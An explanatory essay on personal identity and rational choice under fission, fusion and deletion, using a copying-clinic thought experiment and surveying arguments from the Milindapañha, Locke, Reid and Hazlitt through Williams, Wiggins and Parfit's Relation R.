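# Personal identity and rational choice when an agent can split, merge or end

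## The problem: an agent with two successors, one shared successor or none

The theory of rational choice concerns what a person ought to do, given what she believes and wants. The philosophy of personal identity concerns, among other things, what makes someone at one time the same person as someone at another. Both matter when people choose for the sake of their own future, as when a student saves money or a patient agrees to an operation. Ordinarily, one person will live with the result, and the chooser assumes she will be that person. Philosophers have long imagined cases in which she cannot assume this, because she will divide into two people, merge with someone else, or end with no successor.

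Ada goes to bed tonight in a clinic that will copy her as she sleeps, producing two people. Each will have Ada's memories, character and plans, and will have them because Ada had them. One will wake tomorrow in a red room and the other in a green room. The procedure is the same for both, and apart from colour, the rooms do not differ in any way that matters to Ada. Once awake, neither woman can give the other anything. Before she sleeps, Ada may accept a deal in which the woman in the red room loses 1 unit and the woman in the green room gains 3. If she declines, neither gains or loses anything. A unit is a fixed amount on the scale Ada uses tonight to judge how well a day goes for the person living it.

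Should she accept? Someone who simply adds up the gains and losses will find a net gain of 2 units. Someone who thinks that Ada will wake in the red room, and that the woman in the green room is a stranger who looks like her, will think it a bad deal. Someone who thinks that Ada ends tonight may see the choice as only a matter of charity.

A successor is a later agent who continues from an earlier one, whether or not the two are the same person. In fission, one agent has two or more successors. In fusion, two or more agents share one successor. In deletion, an agent ends and has no successor.

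### Why both women cannot be Ada

Numerical identity is being one and the same thing, not being exactly alike. Two new coins from one die may be exactly alike, but they are still two coins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* points out that the phrase "the same person" obscures this distinction. For example, if an illness has made somebody "a different person", she has changed a great deal, but she must still exist to have changed. The question about Ada is whether she will exist tomorrow and, if so, which woman she will be.

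Ada cannot be both the woman in the red room (Red) and the woman in the green room (Green), although that is the natural first answer. Suppose she is both. Identity is symmetric, so if Ada is Red, then Red is Ada. It is also transitive (if x is y and y is z, then x is z), so if Red is Ada and Ada is Green, then Red is Green. But Red and Green are in different rooms, and if Ada took the deal, one of them is worse off this morning and the other better off. They are therefore not identical, and at least one of the claims that Ada is Red and that Ada is Green must be false.

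The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry applies this argument to a case in which surgeons transplant a person's two brain hemispheres into two empty heads. It also makes the point by counting people. If the original person were both recipients, there would be only one person in the whole story, but the recipients are two people, so there must be at least two.

The argument applies widely because it assumes no theory of what identity consists in. It is most awkward for those who hold that a person is whoever inherits her psychology, because two people can inherit it at once. Someone who takes people to be living organisms can reply more easily that the clinic has ended Ada and made two new organisms (or, in a version where one woman keeps the old body, that Ada is that woman). But the argument doesn't settle which identity claim is false. Parfit's 1971 paper *Personal Identity*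 lists three possibilities for a person who divides: she does not survive, she survives as one of the two, or she survives as both. The first is hard to believe if she would have survived with either successor alone. The second is hard to defend because the case is symmetrical, and nothing about Red makes her a better candidate than Green. The third conflicts with the transitivity of identity, unless "survive" can mean something weaker than identity or there was already more than one person before the division. Philosophers have defended each of these positions.

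Fusion raises the same difficulty with time reversed. Suppose that Ada and a second woman, Bea, fall asleep side by side and one woman, Cora, wakes with the memories of both. If Ada is Cora and Bea is Cora, then Ada is Bea, yet they were two people the night before. Ada now shares one future with another decision-maker, whereas in fission she decides on behalf of two people. Cora will have both Ada's savings and Bea's debts. Ada also can't assume that Cora will want what she wants, so she may provide for a desire that Cora doesn't have. Parfit supposes that when two people with opposed desires fuse, desires of equal strength cancel out, and that a stronger desire survives in a weakened form.

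Deletion produces no conflict with transitivity, because it leaves no later person with whom anybody could identify Ada. It also removes the person whose gains and losses a self-interested chooser would normally consider. It is therefore a mistake to treat fission as a kind of deletion merely because, on some accounts, Ada is neither Red nor Green. To do so is, in Parfit's phrase, to "confuse nought with two". On those accounts Ada loses her identity by multiplying, which leaves two successors, whereas deletion leaves none.

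Whether an agent counts as deleted depends on whether anyone continues from it, not on whether anyone resembles it. If the clinic ended Red at noon and kept no record of her, nobody would continue from her morning, so she would have no successor, even though Green, who is still almost exactly like her, would be alive next door. How much Red would have lost is disputed.

### What the word "I" adds

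Ada's worry tonight is easiest to put in the first person: "Which of them will I be?" The word "I" is an indexical, like "here" or "now", because its reference depends on who says it, where and when. Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, gives the standard demonstration that names and descriptions cannot replace such words. He followed a trail of spilt sugar round a supermarket counter, hoping to warn the shopper whose bag had torn. The trail grew thicker with every lap. He stopped and straightened the bag only when he realised it was in his own cart.

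John Perry's belief that the shopper with the torn bag was making a mess had been true throughout, and it had sent him round the counter. He stopped when he came to believe something he would put as "I am making a mess". The belief that John Perry is making a mess can't replace this one, because it explains his stopping only if he also believes that he is John Perry. Had he believed that he was de Gaulle, the thought that de Gaulle was making a mess would have stopped him just as well. Descriptions have the same problem. If he thinks of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a certain chain of shops, he still has to add "and that is me". And if he has forgotten that he shaved, the belief about the bearded philosopher is false while "I am making a mess" is still true.

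Perry called beliefs about who, where and when one is "locating beliefs", and the usual name is now self-locating beliefs. His two lost campers bring out how they differ from other beliefs: they trust the same guidebook, would mark all the same sentences in it as true, and still disagree about where they are standing. David Lewis pushed the point to its limit in an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) discusses at length. Two gods know every fact about the world they inhabit. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which of the two he is. If that is possible, a complete description of the world leaves something out. (Formal work on such beliefs uses centred worlds, which are possible worlds with a position marked in them.)

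Ada's case depends only on Perry's claim that an indexical can convey information about a thing that another expression for the same thing would not convey. Some critics deny that indexicals are essential to anything. Perry (2022) replies in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* that many of them attack a claim he never made, that a thinker needs an inner word for "I" or "now" before she can act.

Suppose the clinic leaves the lights off in the morning. Red wakes knowing the whole procedure, the colour of both rooms and the terms of the deal, but not whether she is the woman who lost a unit or the one who gained three. Lewis's gods have the same kind of ignorance. Red can end hers by turning on the light and seeing the colour of her room.

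Ada's question, asked the night before, has the same grammar, but it is much less clear that there is anything for her to find out. The two gods already exist, each in one of the two positions, while Ada is in neither room. In *Me, Again*, Ismael (2010) offers an explanation of why the question still feels as if it must have an answer. She argues that people learn to use "I" mechanically, by attaching it to all their own thoughts and treating every occurrence as interchangeable, without needing any idea of what a self is. She compares them to Perry's imaginary people, who never leave home and whose weather reports never mention a place. "Rain today" is enough for them until somebody travels. Similarly, a person who points at some water and says "this river" tacitly assumes that the river doesn't branch. On Ismael's account, "I" rests on a similar assumption about one's stream of mental life,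 and for Ada tonight that assumption is false. If Ismael is right, "Which will I be?" may not pick out a question with one answer, however urgent it feels.

### Where expected utility needs a single successor

The standard theory of rational choice ranks acts by expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act A as

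EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o)

where the sum runs over every possible outcome o, P_A(o) is the probability of o on the supposition that the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o, which most decision theorists now treat as a measure of the agent's preferences. Suppose that the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying an umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the theory recommends the umbrella.

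This formula doesn't mention a later self. It requires that exactly one outcome comes about, but an outcome may contain any number of people, and the utilities need not be selfish. If Ada only wants as much good in the world as possible, the formula applies to her choice. Accepting the deal is certain to lead to a single outcome, in which Red is down 1 and Green is up 3, and she can rank that outcome above the alternative without deciding whether either of them is her.

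The assumption of a single successor comes in with self-interest. An agent who cares about her own future fills in U(o) by finding the person in o who is herself and asking how that person fares. Write s(o) for that person and w for how well a person fares in an outcome. Then

U(o) = w(s(o), o)

and this yields a number only if s(o) is exactly one person. After deletion there is no such person. After fission there are two candidates, with −1 and 3 against their names, and the transitivity argument forbids Ada to say that she is both. After fusion there is only one candidate, Cora, but Ada and Bea cannot both be her, and nothing in the case as described gives Ada a better claim than Bea to put Cora in the place of s(o).

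The outcomes in the formula must exclude one another, but here "I wake in the red room" and "I wake in the green room" both happen. This is a problem for giving each a probability of one half, which would make the deal worth ½ × (−1) + ½ × 3 = 1. It is also unclear what the one half would measure, since Ada may know everything about the coming night. Alternatively, she can leave the probabilities alone and build her divided concern into U by giving each woman a share of it, called a successor weight. Equal weights of one half again make the deal worth 1, full concern for each woman makes it worth 2, and concern for Red alone makes it worth −1. The formula takes U as given, so it doesn't determine which weights Ada should use.

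A further complication arises when the number of successors varies from act to act. Ordinarily, adding the same constant to every utility doesn't change which act expected utility theory ranks best. But suppose that Ada adds up how well each of her successors fares, and compares an ordinary night, which leaves one successor at 5, with a copying that leaves two at 3 each. Copying wins by 6 to 5, but if we subtract 4 from each successor's figure, it loses by −2 to 1. An agent who adds across successors therefore needs a fixed zero, the level at which having a successor is neither better nor worse than not having one. Averaging avoids this reversal, since 3 is less than 5 wherever we put the zero, but it gives no answer for deletion, which leaves no successors to average over.

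Ada avoids the familiar problem of comparing different people's gains. If utility measures preference, there is no clear way to compare Alice's gains with Bob's, because no single set of preferences covers both their lives. Ada's preferences tonight cover both Red's life and Green's, and both women will start the day with those preferences. The comparison gets harder the longer they live apart.

### Four questions

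The literature on these cases often treats as one question what are really four:

1. Who is identical to whom? Ada may be Red, or Green, or neither.
2. Whom should she care about, in the special way in which people care about their own future?
3. What should she anticipate? To anticipate an experience is to expect it as one's own, which is more than believing that someone will have it.
4. What should she do about the deal?

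It is natural to work down the list, letting each answer fix the next, but philosophers dispute the step from identity to concern. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on personal identity shows how natural the step is. Surgeons are about to put your brain into another person's head, and whoever wakes will be in terrible pain unless one of you pays a large sum beforehand. If you are both entirely selfish, which of you has reason to pay? Most people will want to know first which of you the patient will be. Ernest Sosa and Trenton Merricks have defended the step from identity to concern. Parfit rejected it because he thought concern properly follows psychological ties of the kind he later named Relation R, and these can hold between Ada and both women even if she is neither.

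It is also not obvious that a better theory of identity would settle the practical questions. Jacob Ross has argued that fission cases force us to give up basic intuitions of everyday ethical thinking, and that the conflict remains even if we deny that a person who divides ceases to exist. Noonan (2023), in *Fission, Self‑Interest and Commonsense Ethics*, rejects both claims. They disagree about how far an answer to the first question can help answer the second and the fourth.

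It can also be rational to anticipate the experiences of a successor who is not identical to oneself, and whether it is may depend on how the successor comes about. *Personal Identity, Substantial Change, and the Significance of Becoming* argues that it is rational to anticipate the experiences of a person who results from one's fission, but not those of a replica, because one becomes only the first. On that view, Ada ought to ask the clinic whether it will divide her or build replicas of her, even if Red and Green would feel no difference in the morning.

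Finally, what Ada should expect need not determine how she should choose. On some accounts of fission, a well-informed person should expect to have both successors' experiences, separately but at the same time. Tappenden (2010), in *Expectancy and rational action prior to personal fission*, argues that, with some qualification, she can still reasonably act as though she faced alternative possible outcomes with precise probabilities. Ada could then be certain that she will see red walls and certain that she will see green walls, yet choose as if a lottery would send her to only one room. If she treats the red room as having probability p, the deal is worth 3 − 4p to her, and she should take it whenever p is below three quarters. It is much harder to say what could make one value of p the right one when she is certain that both women will wake.

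## The flame simile and the first duplication arguments, to 1805

Long before philosophers imagined clinics like Ada's, Buddhist writers described persons in a way that allows one person to become two. The best-known example is the *Milindapañha*, a Pali dialogue between Milinda, a Greek king of Bactria, and a monk called Nāgasena. Pesala (2001), in *The Debate of King Milinda*, dates it to about the first century BC.

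### The lamp and the flame

In the English translation *The Questions of King Milinda*, the king asks whether someone who is born stays the same or becomes another. Nāgasena replies, "Neither the same nor another." The king at first thinks he is a different person from the baby he once was. Nāgasena objects that the grown king would then have no mother and no teacher, and that one person would commit a crime while another lost his hands for it. Nāgasena says he is the same person he was as a baby, because the body unites all the states of his life.

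He then asks the king to imagine a lamp that burns all night. The flame is not the same from one watch of the night to the next, yet there is only one lamp. Nāgasena says a person continues in the same way, with one state arising as another passes away. He adds that milk turns into curds, then butter, then ghee, which is not the same thing as the milk but came from it.

Another passage rules out reading the self as the lamp, which stays put while the flames come and go. In Kelly's translation, in *Questions on Distinguishing Characteristics*, the king asks how there can be rebirth if nothing transmigrates. Nāgasena asks whether anything crosses over when someone lights one lamp from another, and the king agrees that nothing does. There are now two lamps, connected only by the lighting. The king also agrees that the verse he learned as a boy did not leave his teacher. When asked directly whether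 there is a soul, Nāgasena says that in ultimate reality there is none to find.

"Neither the same nor another" is consistent if "the same" means numerically identical and "another" means something stronger than numerically distinct, such as a person with no connection to the baby. If both terms concerned numerical identity, the phrase would be a contradiction, because the man and the baby either are one thing or are not. When Nāgasena calls himself the same person he was as a baby, he is presumably speaking as people ordinarily do.

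The similes suggest a view of persons that comes down to three claims:

1. A person consists of momentary bodily and mental states, with no self in addition to them.
2. Each state causes the next, and this causal link makes them states of one person.
3. Nothing passes from one state to the next. Memories and character reappear because each state causes a later one like it.

"Passing-flame view" is a convenient description of this position, not an established term. The first claim also goes further than the passages do, because the watches of a night last for hours. It was later Buddhist philosophers who argued systematically that things last only a moment. (Parfit cited the dialogue in support of his own reductionism, and Hanner (2018), in *Buddhism as Reductionism*, traces how his categories have shaped modern readings of Buddhist doctrine.)

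One flame can light two lamps, and two flames held together can burn as one. Neither event raises a puzzle about identity, because nobody has claimed that the later flame is the earlier one. The argument from transitivity needs the premises that Ada is Red and that Ada is Green, and someone who holds the passing-flame view rejects both. Ada's last state tonight causes the first state of each woman tomorrow, and there is no further fact about where Ada has gone. If she asks which of them she will be, the answer is the same as on any other night. Strictly speaking, she will not be anyone who wakes tomorrow, though whoever wakes will be causally connected to her.

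That removes the contradiction but leaves open how much Ada should care about either woman. Suppose she can give up 1.5 units this evening so that each of them gains 1 tomorrow. If she cares about each as much as she normally cares about her own future, the gain is worth 2 to her and she should agree. If she divides her normal concern equally between them, it is worth only 1 and she should refuse. The simile could support either answer, and it can't settle which is right because flames have no interests. A flame burns no lower after lighting a second lamp, which suggests undivided concern, but two wicks drawing on one supply of oil use it up sooner, which suggests divided concern.

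The second claim is also too broad. A pupil recites a verse because his teacher recited it, but nobody thinks the pupil is the teacher's successor. If every kind of causal influence counted, everyone Ada influenced would be her successor. Someone who holds the passing-flame view has to say which causal links make two states belong to one person, and the lamp simile doesn't settle that either.

### The mango thief

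If nobody passes from one body to the next, the king asks in Kelly's translation, doesn't a wrongdoer escape his evil deeds? Nāgasena replies with the case of a man who steals mangoes. The king says the thief deserves punishment even though the mangoes he took are not the ones the owner planted, because the stolen mangoes came from the planted ones. In the same way, Nāgasena says, the deeds someone does in this mind and body lead to rebirth in another, so he is not free of them. Elsewhere in the dialogue, a man's lamp sets fire to the thatch and burns down a village. He pleads that the flame he was eating by was not the fire that destroyed the village, but the king sides with the villagers because one fire came from the other.

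The owner has a right to whatever grows from what he planted, and the villagers have a complaint against the man whose lamp started the fire. In both cases Nāgasena bases the claim on causal descent, where most people would base it on identity. This is the closest the dialogue comes to a theory of reasons.

The argument explains why the king may punish someone who is not strictly identical to the offender. It is less useful to a thief thinking about his next life, who learns only that somebody will suffer because of what he does. His victims will suffer because of it too, and that evidently doesn't bother him. The argument doesn't explain why his successor's suffering should move him in a way that theirs does not.

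The mango example also leaves open how punishment and repayment should be divided when a person splits. One planted mango can yield a hundred fruits, and the owner owns all of them outright. By analogy, if Ada had robbed a neighbour before she went to the clinic, Red and Green would both inherit her guilt. It wouldn't follow that each should serve the full sentence, still less that the neighbour could recover the money twice.

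### Locke, Clarke and Collins

Responsibility was also at the centre of the English debate. John Locke called "person" a forensic term, one that belongs to questions of law and desert. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* explains, on his account of 1694 a later person is identical to an earlier one if the later person's consciousness extends back to the earlier one's thoughts and actions. Most readers take this to mean that she remembers them. She need not have the same body or soul. If Locke's little finger were cut off and his consciousness went with it, the finger would be the same self that had been concerned for his whole body the day before. Locke believed that God's sentence on the Day of Judgment would be just because people would be conscious of having done the things for which they suffer.

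Locke also imagined one soul with two separate streams of consciousness, thinking in Castor while Pollux sleeps and in Pollux while Castor sleeps. He held that they would be two persons, since neither is ever aware of the other's thoughts. He didn't consider the reverse, in which two people remember one past. The historian Raymond Martin has suggested that the finger case may be the first example of fission in this literature, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a finger can't act and that Locke doesn't make clear how it and the rest of the man each resemble the original.

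The missing case came up in an exchange of pamphlets between Samuel Clarke and Anthony Collins from 1706 to 1708. Henry Dodwell had argued that the soul is naturally mortal. Clarke attacked him, and Collins took Dodwell's side. William Uzgalis describes the exchange as largely about whether a materialist account of the mind is possible. Clarke defended an immaterial soul and held that identity requires the same substance, so a ship must keep all its timbers to remain the same ship. Collins followed Locke. He thought a brain can replace all its particles and still keep a memory, provided the new particles take on the impression before the old ones have gone. This process is close to one lamp lighting another.

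Clarke objected that the consciousness of the new particles is only similar to the old one. If similarity were enough to make someone the same person, God could give the same memories to many people at once. Each would be the person who had done the remembered deeds, so they would all be one person while remaining many. The same reasoning shows why Ada cannot be both women in the clinic case.

Clarke's argument refutes the view that inheriting someone's consciousness is always enough to make one that person. It doesn't show that an immaterial soul makes someone the same person, since one could instead deny that any of the many people who inherit the consciousness is the original. Nor does it refute someone who, like Nāgasena, never claimed strict identity. The argument was awkward for Locke's followers because they had tied justice to identity. Each of the inheritors would remember the original's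 sin, so by Locke's test God could justly sentence them all.

Isaac Watts, better known for his hymns, also challenged the memory account. He supposed that the emperor Domitian was mad enough to "remember" building Rome. If that made him Romulus, the same madness could make him Plato and twenty others as well. The case resembles fusion in that one man would inherit several people's pasts, but none of them did anything to cause it. It therefore does no damage to the passing-flame view, which requires a causal link, as when one lamp lights another.

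In 1736, Joseph Butler argued that, on Locke's account, today's self is only "another like self" that has taken the place of yesterday's. It would then be a mistake to think we have any interest in what happens to us tomorrow. Butler took this to refute Locke. Nāgasena would have accepted most of this description of the self, and the dispute between them is over whether the loss of interest follows from it.

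### Reid's brain

Thomas Reid returned to duplication in a letter of 1775 about Joseph Priestley, who held that human beings are wholly material. Reid imagined that his brain lost its structure and that some hundreds of years later the same materials were formed into an intelligent being again. He asked whether that being would be him, and whether, if two or three such beings were made out of his brain, they would all be him and therefore one and the same being.

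Reid clearly expected the answer to be no. His version blocks a reply that materialists could make to Clarke, that God's duplicates are made of the wrong matter. Reid's beings are all made of matter from his own brain, so a materialist must either find another basis for choosing between them or say that none of them is Reid.

Reid's more famous objection, published in 1785, concerns an officer who remembers stealing apples as a boy, and who as an old general remembers being an officer but not stealing the apples. On Locke's account, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, yet the general is not the boy. A defender of Locke can reply that identity runs through a chain of overlapping memories. This reply doesn't resolve the case of the beings made from Reid's brain, because a chain of memories can branch and connect Reid to more than one of them.

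### Hazlitt's hundred selves

William Hazlitt, later famous as an essayist and critic, used duplication in an argument about choice. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Hazlitt*, he began developing what he called his "metaphysical discovery" as a student at a Dissenting academy, and in 1798 he struggled to explain it to Coleridge on a walk. He published it in 1805 as *An Essay on the Principles of Human Action*. He was arguing against the doctrine that people are naturally selfish because everyone has a necessary interest in his own future welfare and can have no such interest in anyone else's.

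Hazlitt recalls that the argument came to him while he was wondering whether it could be virtuous to sacrifice one's own final happiness for other people. He asked why he shouldn't agree to suffer if that would save twenty others. The obvious answer was that he would be the one who suffered. However little he cared now, he would still be the same man when the time came, and he would remember his choice and bitterly regret it.

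This answer rests on the continuation of his consciousness after death, so he asked what would happen if that consciousness went to some other being. It seemed he would have no self except the one that consciousness formed. But God could then give it to a hundred beings as easily as to one. He asked, "Am I equally interested in the fate of all?" and, if he had to pick one as his representative, how he was to choose.

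Clarke and Reid had asked who such beings would be, whereas Hazlitt asks for whose sake he should act. Any answer is awkward for someone who believes in natural selfishness. If Hazlitt has the same necessary interest in all hundred beings, self-interest has become an interest in a hundred separate people whose welfare may conflict. If he has it in only one, something must single that one out, and nothing does. If he has it in none, his interest in an ordinary future must depend on God's not having made any extra copies. Yet Hazlitt insists that what he is now can't depend on whether his consciousness later ends, resumes or multiplies. He doesn't set out the alternatives this way, but he thought the questions put an end to his speculations about "absolute self-interest".

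Hazlitt's positive case starts from the fact that all voluntary action concerns the future, since nobody can choose to bring about what already exists. Sensation and memory give a person only his own present and past feelings, so he can neither feel nor remember another man's burn. No faculty gives him his future feelings in advance. He can only imagine them, and he uses the same faculty to imagine other people's feelings. A child who pulls back from the fire has to picture a self who does not yet exist and a pain that nobody is feeling. If that idea can move him, Hazlitt argues, so can the idea of another child's hand in the flames.

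Hazlitt answers the objection that the child will be the same person when the pain comes by arguing that sameness of person consists in the connection between present and past feelings, so it can't give the child a present interest in future pain. He compares it to a river, whose size and taste depend on the water that has already flowed into it, not on what will join it downstream. The child *will have* an interest in tomorrow's pain, but it doesn't follow that he *has* one today. Hazlitt grants that someone may have a real interest in a thing without feeling it. But he argues that if the interest is real because the pain will really occur, the child has an equally real interest in other people's future pain.

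The example of the hundred beings rules out the reply that identity gives a person a special tie to his future even though no faculty does. If a consciousness can continue in a hundred places, it cannot pick out the one future that is supposed to be his. The claim about imagination would stand without this example.

Hazlitt accepts that people are selfish. He thinks this is because we know our own feelings better than anyone else's and can imagine them more vividly, and because habit and the word "self" then make this difference of degree seem like a difference of kind. He had once put his arm out of joint, and for years afterwards he felt a twitch in it whenever he saw someone with an arm bound up. Martin (2003), in *Self-concern from Priestley to Hazlitt*, summarises Hazlitt's conclusion as the claim that each of us is no more related to his own future self than to anybody else's. That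 is right about the kind of relation, though Hazlitt allows that we can usually imagine our own future more easily.

Someone who believes in special concern for one's own future can reply that she would have it for all hundred beings and for nobody else. Her self-interest would then have many objects but would still differ from benevolence, and Hazlitt's questions alone don't show that this position is incoherent. To rule it out, he needs his claim about imagination. That claim is about what can move people to act, and it doesn't establish that a person has no more *reason* to provide for those who will carry on her life than for strangers. His remark that everyone's future pain is equally real supports this further conclusion, but it amounts to a moral view that an egoist will not accept.

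Hazlitt's account also applies differently before and after a division. In the morning Red and Green each look back on one past, and each can regret what Ada did without choosing between pasts. Hazlitt says that remorse would be just as strong whether one was really the same being or only had the same consciousness renewed. Only Ada, looking forward, has to decide whose interests to count. If the strength of her concern follows her imagination, she may care more about whichever room she can picture better, which explains her preference but doesn't justify it. Hazlitt's ideal is to proportion concern to the good one can do, regardless of who benefits. By that standard Ada should accept the clinic's deal for its net gain, but she should also accept it if the two women were strangers to her and to each other.

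His publisher printed 250 copies, and there was no second edition in his lifetime. In *Fission Examples in the Eighteenth and Early Nineteenth Century Personal Identity Debate* (1998), Martin, Barresi and Giovannelli find that by the end of the eighteenth century writers had used fission to suggest that identity is not what matters in survival, but the discussion was then forgotten.

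## Fission, fusion and the claim that identity is not what matters, 1956 to 1984

Bernard Williams's paper *Personal Identity and Individuation* (1956–57) brought duplication back into philosophy. In his example, a man called Charles wakes up claiming to remember the life of Guy Fawkes, who tried to blow up Parliament in 1605, and historians find that his story is right wherever they can check it. Williams argued that this would not make Charles Fawkes, because the same thing could happen on the same morning to Charles's brother Robert. The brothers can't both be Fawkes, for the same reason that Ada can't be both Red and Green, and nothing favours one brother over the other. The best description is that both have somehow become like Fawkes. Williams saw no reason to describe Charles any differently if nothing happens to Robert.

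That last step goes further than Clarke's argument, which shows at most that inheriting someone's consciousness is not always enough to make one that person. Williams took the possibility of a rival to show that it is never enough, even for a single claimant. He assumed that whether Charles is Fawkes depends only on how Charles is related to Fawkes, and not on what happens to Robert. A defender of the memory view can drop this assumption and say that Charles is Fawkes provided nobody else has an equal claim. But then Fawkes would cease to exist if Robert woke up with an equal claim. Williams concluded that a person's identity requires the continuity of his body.

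### Dividing the brain

David Wiggins showed in *Identity and Spatio-Temporal Continuity* (1967) that Williams's own view was also vulnerable to duplication, even though one human body does not normally become two. Sydney Shoemaker had already imagined surgeons moving a man's brain into another man's head, and many philosophers agreed that the man would go where his brain went. Wiggins imagined dividing the brain and putting each half in a new body. Each recipient would have the original man's memories and character, as well as a living part of his brain.

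Williams knew that an amoeba can divide, but he still thought bodily continuity was a better criterion of identity than memory, because anyone who traced a body's whole path would discover the division. Tracing the path can show an observer that a division has occurred, but not which resulting individual, if either, is the original. Wiggins responded by requiring that whatever sustains a person's mental life continue in one piece, with no part breaking away to function on its own.

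Surgeons cannot perform the operation in Wiggins's case, and in most people the two hemispheres have somewhat different abilities. Whether these limits matter depends on the purpose of the case. Einstein learned something by asking what he would see if he travelled beside a beam of light, which the laws of nature forbid. Wiggins's case separates things that always go together in ordinary life, so that people can ask which of them they care about.

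### Parfit's argument from division

Williams and Wiggins wanted to know who the later people are. Derek Parfit asked whether the answer matters. He first published his argument in 1971, and its fullest statement is by Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*. Applied to Ada, with surgeons in place of the clinic's copying machine, it runs as follows:

1. If surgeons transplant one of Ada's hemispheres into a new body and destroy the other, she survives.
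2. If they transplant both hemispheres into two bodies, her relation to each recipient contains everything it would have contained had the other transplant failed. A double success cannot be worse for her than a single one.
3. Ada is identical to neither recipient.
4. So what matters in survival can be present without identity, and identity is not what matters.

The first premise draws on real cases in which people survived the destruction of half their brain. The second restates Parfit's question, "How could a double success be a failure?", as a claim. The third follows from the transitivity of identity and the lack of any reason to prefer one recipient over the other. Parfit claimed only that division is nothing like death, not that it is exactly as good as ordinary survival. The two resulting people would have difficulty sharing one home and one marriage, though they could also pursue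 two careers.

Readers often think Parfit argued from a theory of what does matter. David Lewis read him as saying that psychological continuity is what matters, that it can hold between one person and two, and that identity therefore can't be what matters. Anthony Brueckner objected that this reasoning assumes what is at issue. Parfit (1993) replied that he had not mentioned psychological continuity at that point in his argument. He needed only the claims that identity is a one-to-one relation and that what matters need not be.

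Critics have attacked each premise. Eric Olson, who holds that people are organisms, rejects the first, because transplanting a hemisphere leaves the organism behind, just as transplanting a liver does. Without that premise the argument fails, but this doesn't show that identity matters. If the recipient of Ada's single hemisphere would have her memories and plans, most people will think Ada should care about that recipient as she cares about herself. Olson accepts that such concern doesn't always follow identity, so he reaches something close to Parfit's conclusion without relying on a case of fission.

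Peter Unger resists the second premise by arguing that a person who divides loses the focus of her life, because no single later person carries that life on. He holds that this can be a serious loss even when both recipients flourish. Anyone who accepts the first and third premises and still holds that identity is what matters must also reject the second. But it is hard to explain how Green's waking up could take anything important away from Ada's relation to Red, who may never learn that Green exists.

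Lewis rejected the third premise, claiming that two people had been present all along. Richard Swinburne, who believes in immaterial souls, also rejects it because Ada's soul may have gone with one of the hemispheres, even if nobody could tell which. Mark Johnston agrees that Ada may reasonably care about both recipients but disputes Parfit's conclusion that identity is not what matters.

Another difficulty is that people seem able to anticipate only their own experiences. A father may care more about his child's pain than about his own, but he cannot dread having it. If special concern goes with anticipation, and anticipation requires identity, that is a problem for Parfit's conclusion that identity is not what matters. Parfit considered a "quasi-anticipation" that would not require identity, but was not convinced by it. Weber replies in *Anticipation and Prudential Concern* that anticipation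 itself does not require identity. Suppose a man is about to divide, and only one of his successors will have an injection, in a red room. If the man imagines seeing the red walls and feeling the needle, he is anticipating that successor's experiences. If he hears that this successor will be tortured, he will feel dread and not merely pity.

### Relation R

Parfit argues that Relation R, rather than identity, is what matters, and that this is why division isn't like death. He defines Relation R as psychological connectedness and/or continuity, with the right kind of cause.

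Connectedness consists of direct psychological links, such as those between an experience and a later memory of it, between an intention and the act that carries it out, or those that hold when a belief, desire or character trait persists. There can be thousands of these links between two people or only one, so connectedness comes in degrees. Parfit calls it strong when the number of direct links over a day is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly all actual people. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Unlike connectedness, it does not come in degrees, because an unbroken chain either reaches from one person to another or does not.

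Suppose that in nearly everyone's life 1,000 direct links hold between one day and the next, so that strong connectedness requires 500, and that a fifth of the remaining links disappear with each further day. A woman then has 1,000 links between Monday and Tuesday, 800 between Monday and Wednesday, and only about 262 (1,000 × 0.8⁶) between one Monday and the next, too few for strong connectedness. Yet each day is strongly connected to the day before, so the woman on the second Monday is continuous with the woman on the first. Strong connectedness is therefore not transitive, as identity is, so identity can't consist in it. Continuity is transitive, at least if one follows the chain in a single direction through time. It leads forward from Ada to both Red and Green, and on Parfit's account it becomes identity only when it does not branch.

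Joseph Butler had objected that memory cannot make someone the same person, because remembering an experience presupposes that it was one's own. Parfit's reply uses a wider notion, quasi-memory, which Shoemaker had introduced. A person quasi-remembers an experience if she seems to remember it, somebody had it, and the apparent memory depends on it in the right way. In Parfit's example, surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into the brain of Jane, who has never been to Italy. She seems to remember lightning striking a bell tower in Venice, and Paul confirms that he saw it. Jane now knows what the flash looked like to Paul, without having to conclude that she was there. In the same way, Red and Green can each quasi-remember Ada's childhood, and we need not first decide whether it was theirs.

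Versions of the psychological account differ over what must cause psychological continuity for identity to hold. On the narrowest version, only the normal cause counts, which in practice means the survival of the brain. On wider versions, any reliable cause will do, or any cause at all. Parfit compares a blind person whose artificial eyes send the usual signals along the optic nerve. Even if this isn't seeing, he argues, it is just as good as seeing. He likewise thinks that psychological continuity with an unusual cause is as good as what people ordinarily have, even if it doesn't amount to identity.

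His account also explains why he was so confident in the second premise. If identity is Relation R without branching, then dividing Ada introduces branching but leaves Relation R intact. Anyone who treats division as death must therefore hold that nearly all the value of surviving comes from being related in this way to only one person.

### The branch line

Relation R has its most surprising implication in Parfit's story about a machine that replicates people. A traveller enters a cubicle on Earth and presses a button. A scanner records the exact state of all his cells while destroying his brain and body, and sends the record to Mars by radio. A machine there uses new matter to build an exact replica, down to the cut on his lip from shaving that morning. The traveller makes this journey many times. One day he presses the button and remains conscious. An attendant explains that a new scanner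 records people without destroying them, so he can soon talk to himself on Mars. He then learns that the scanner has damaged his heart and that he will die within days.

The man on Earth and his replica are clearly two people, since they can talk to each other and when one pinches himself the other feels nothing. The replica promises to look after the man's wife and children and to finish his book, and he has forty years to do it. The dying man finds this only a little consoling. He is right if identity is what matters, because he then faces something little better than any other death. But if Relation R is what matters, whatever causes it, having a replica who lives on is roughly as good for him as living on himself.

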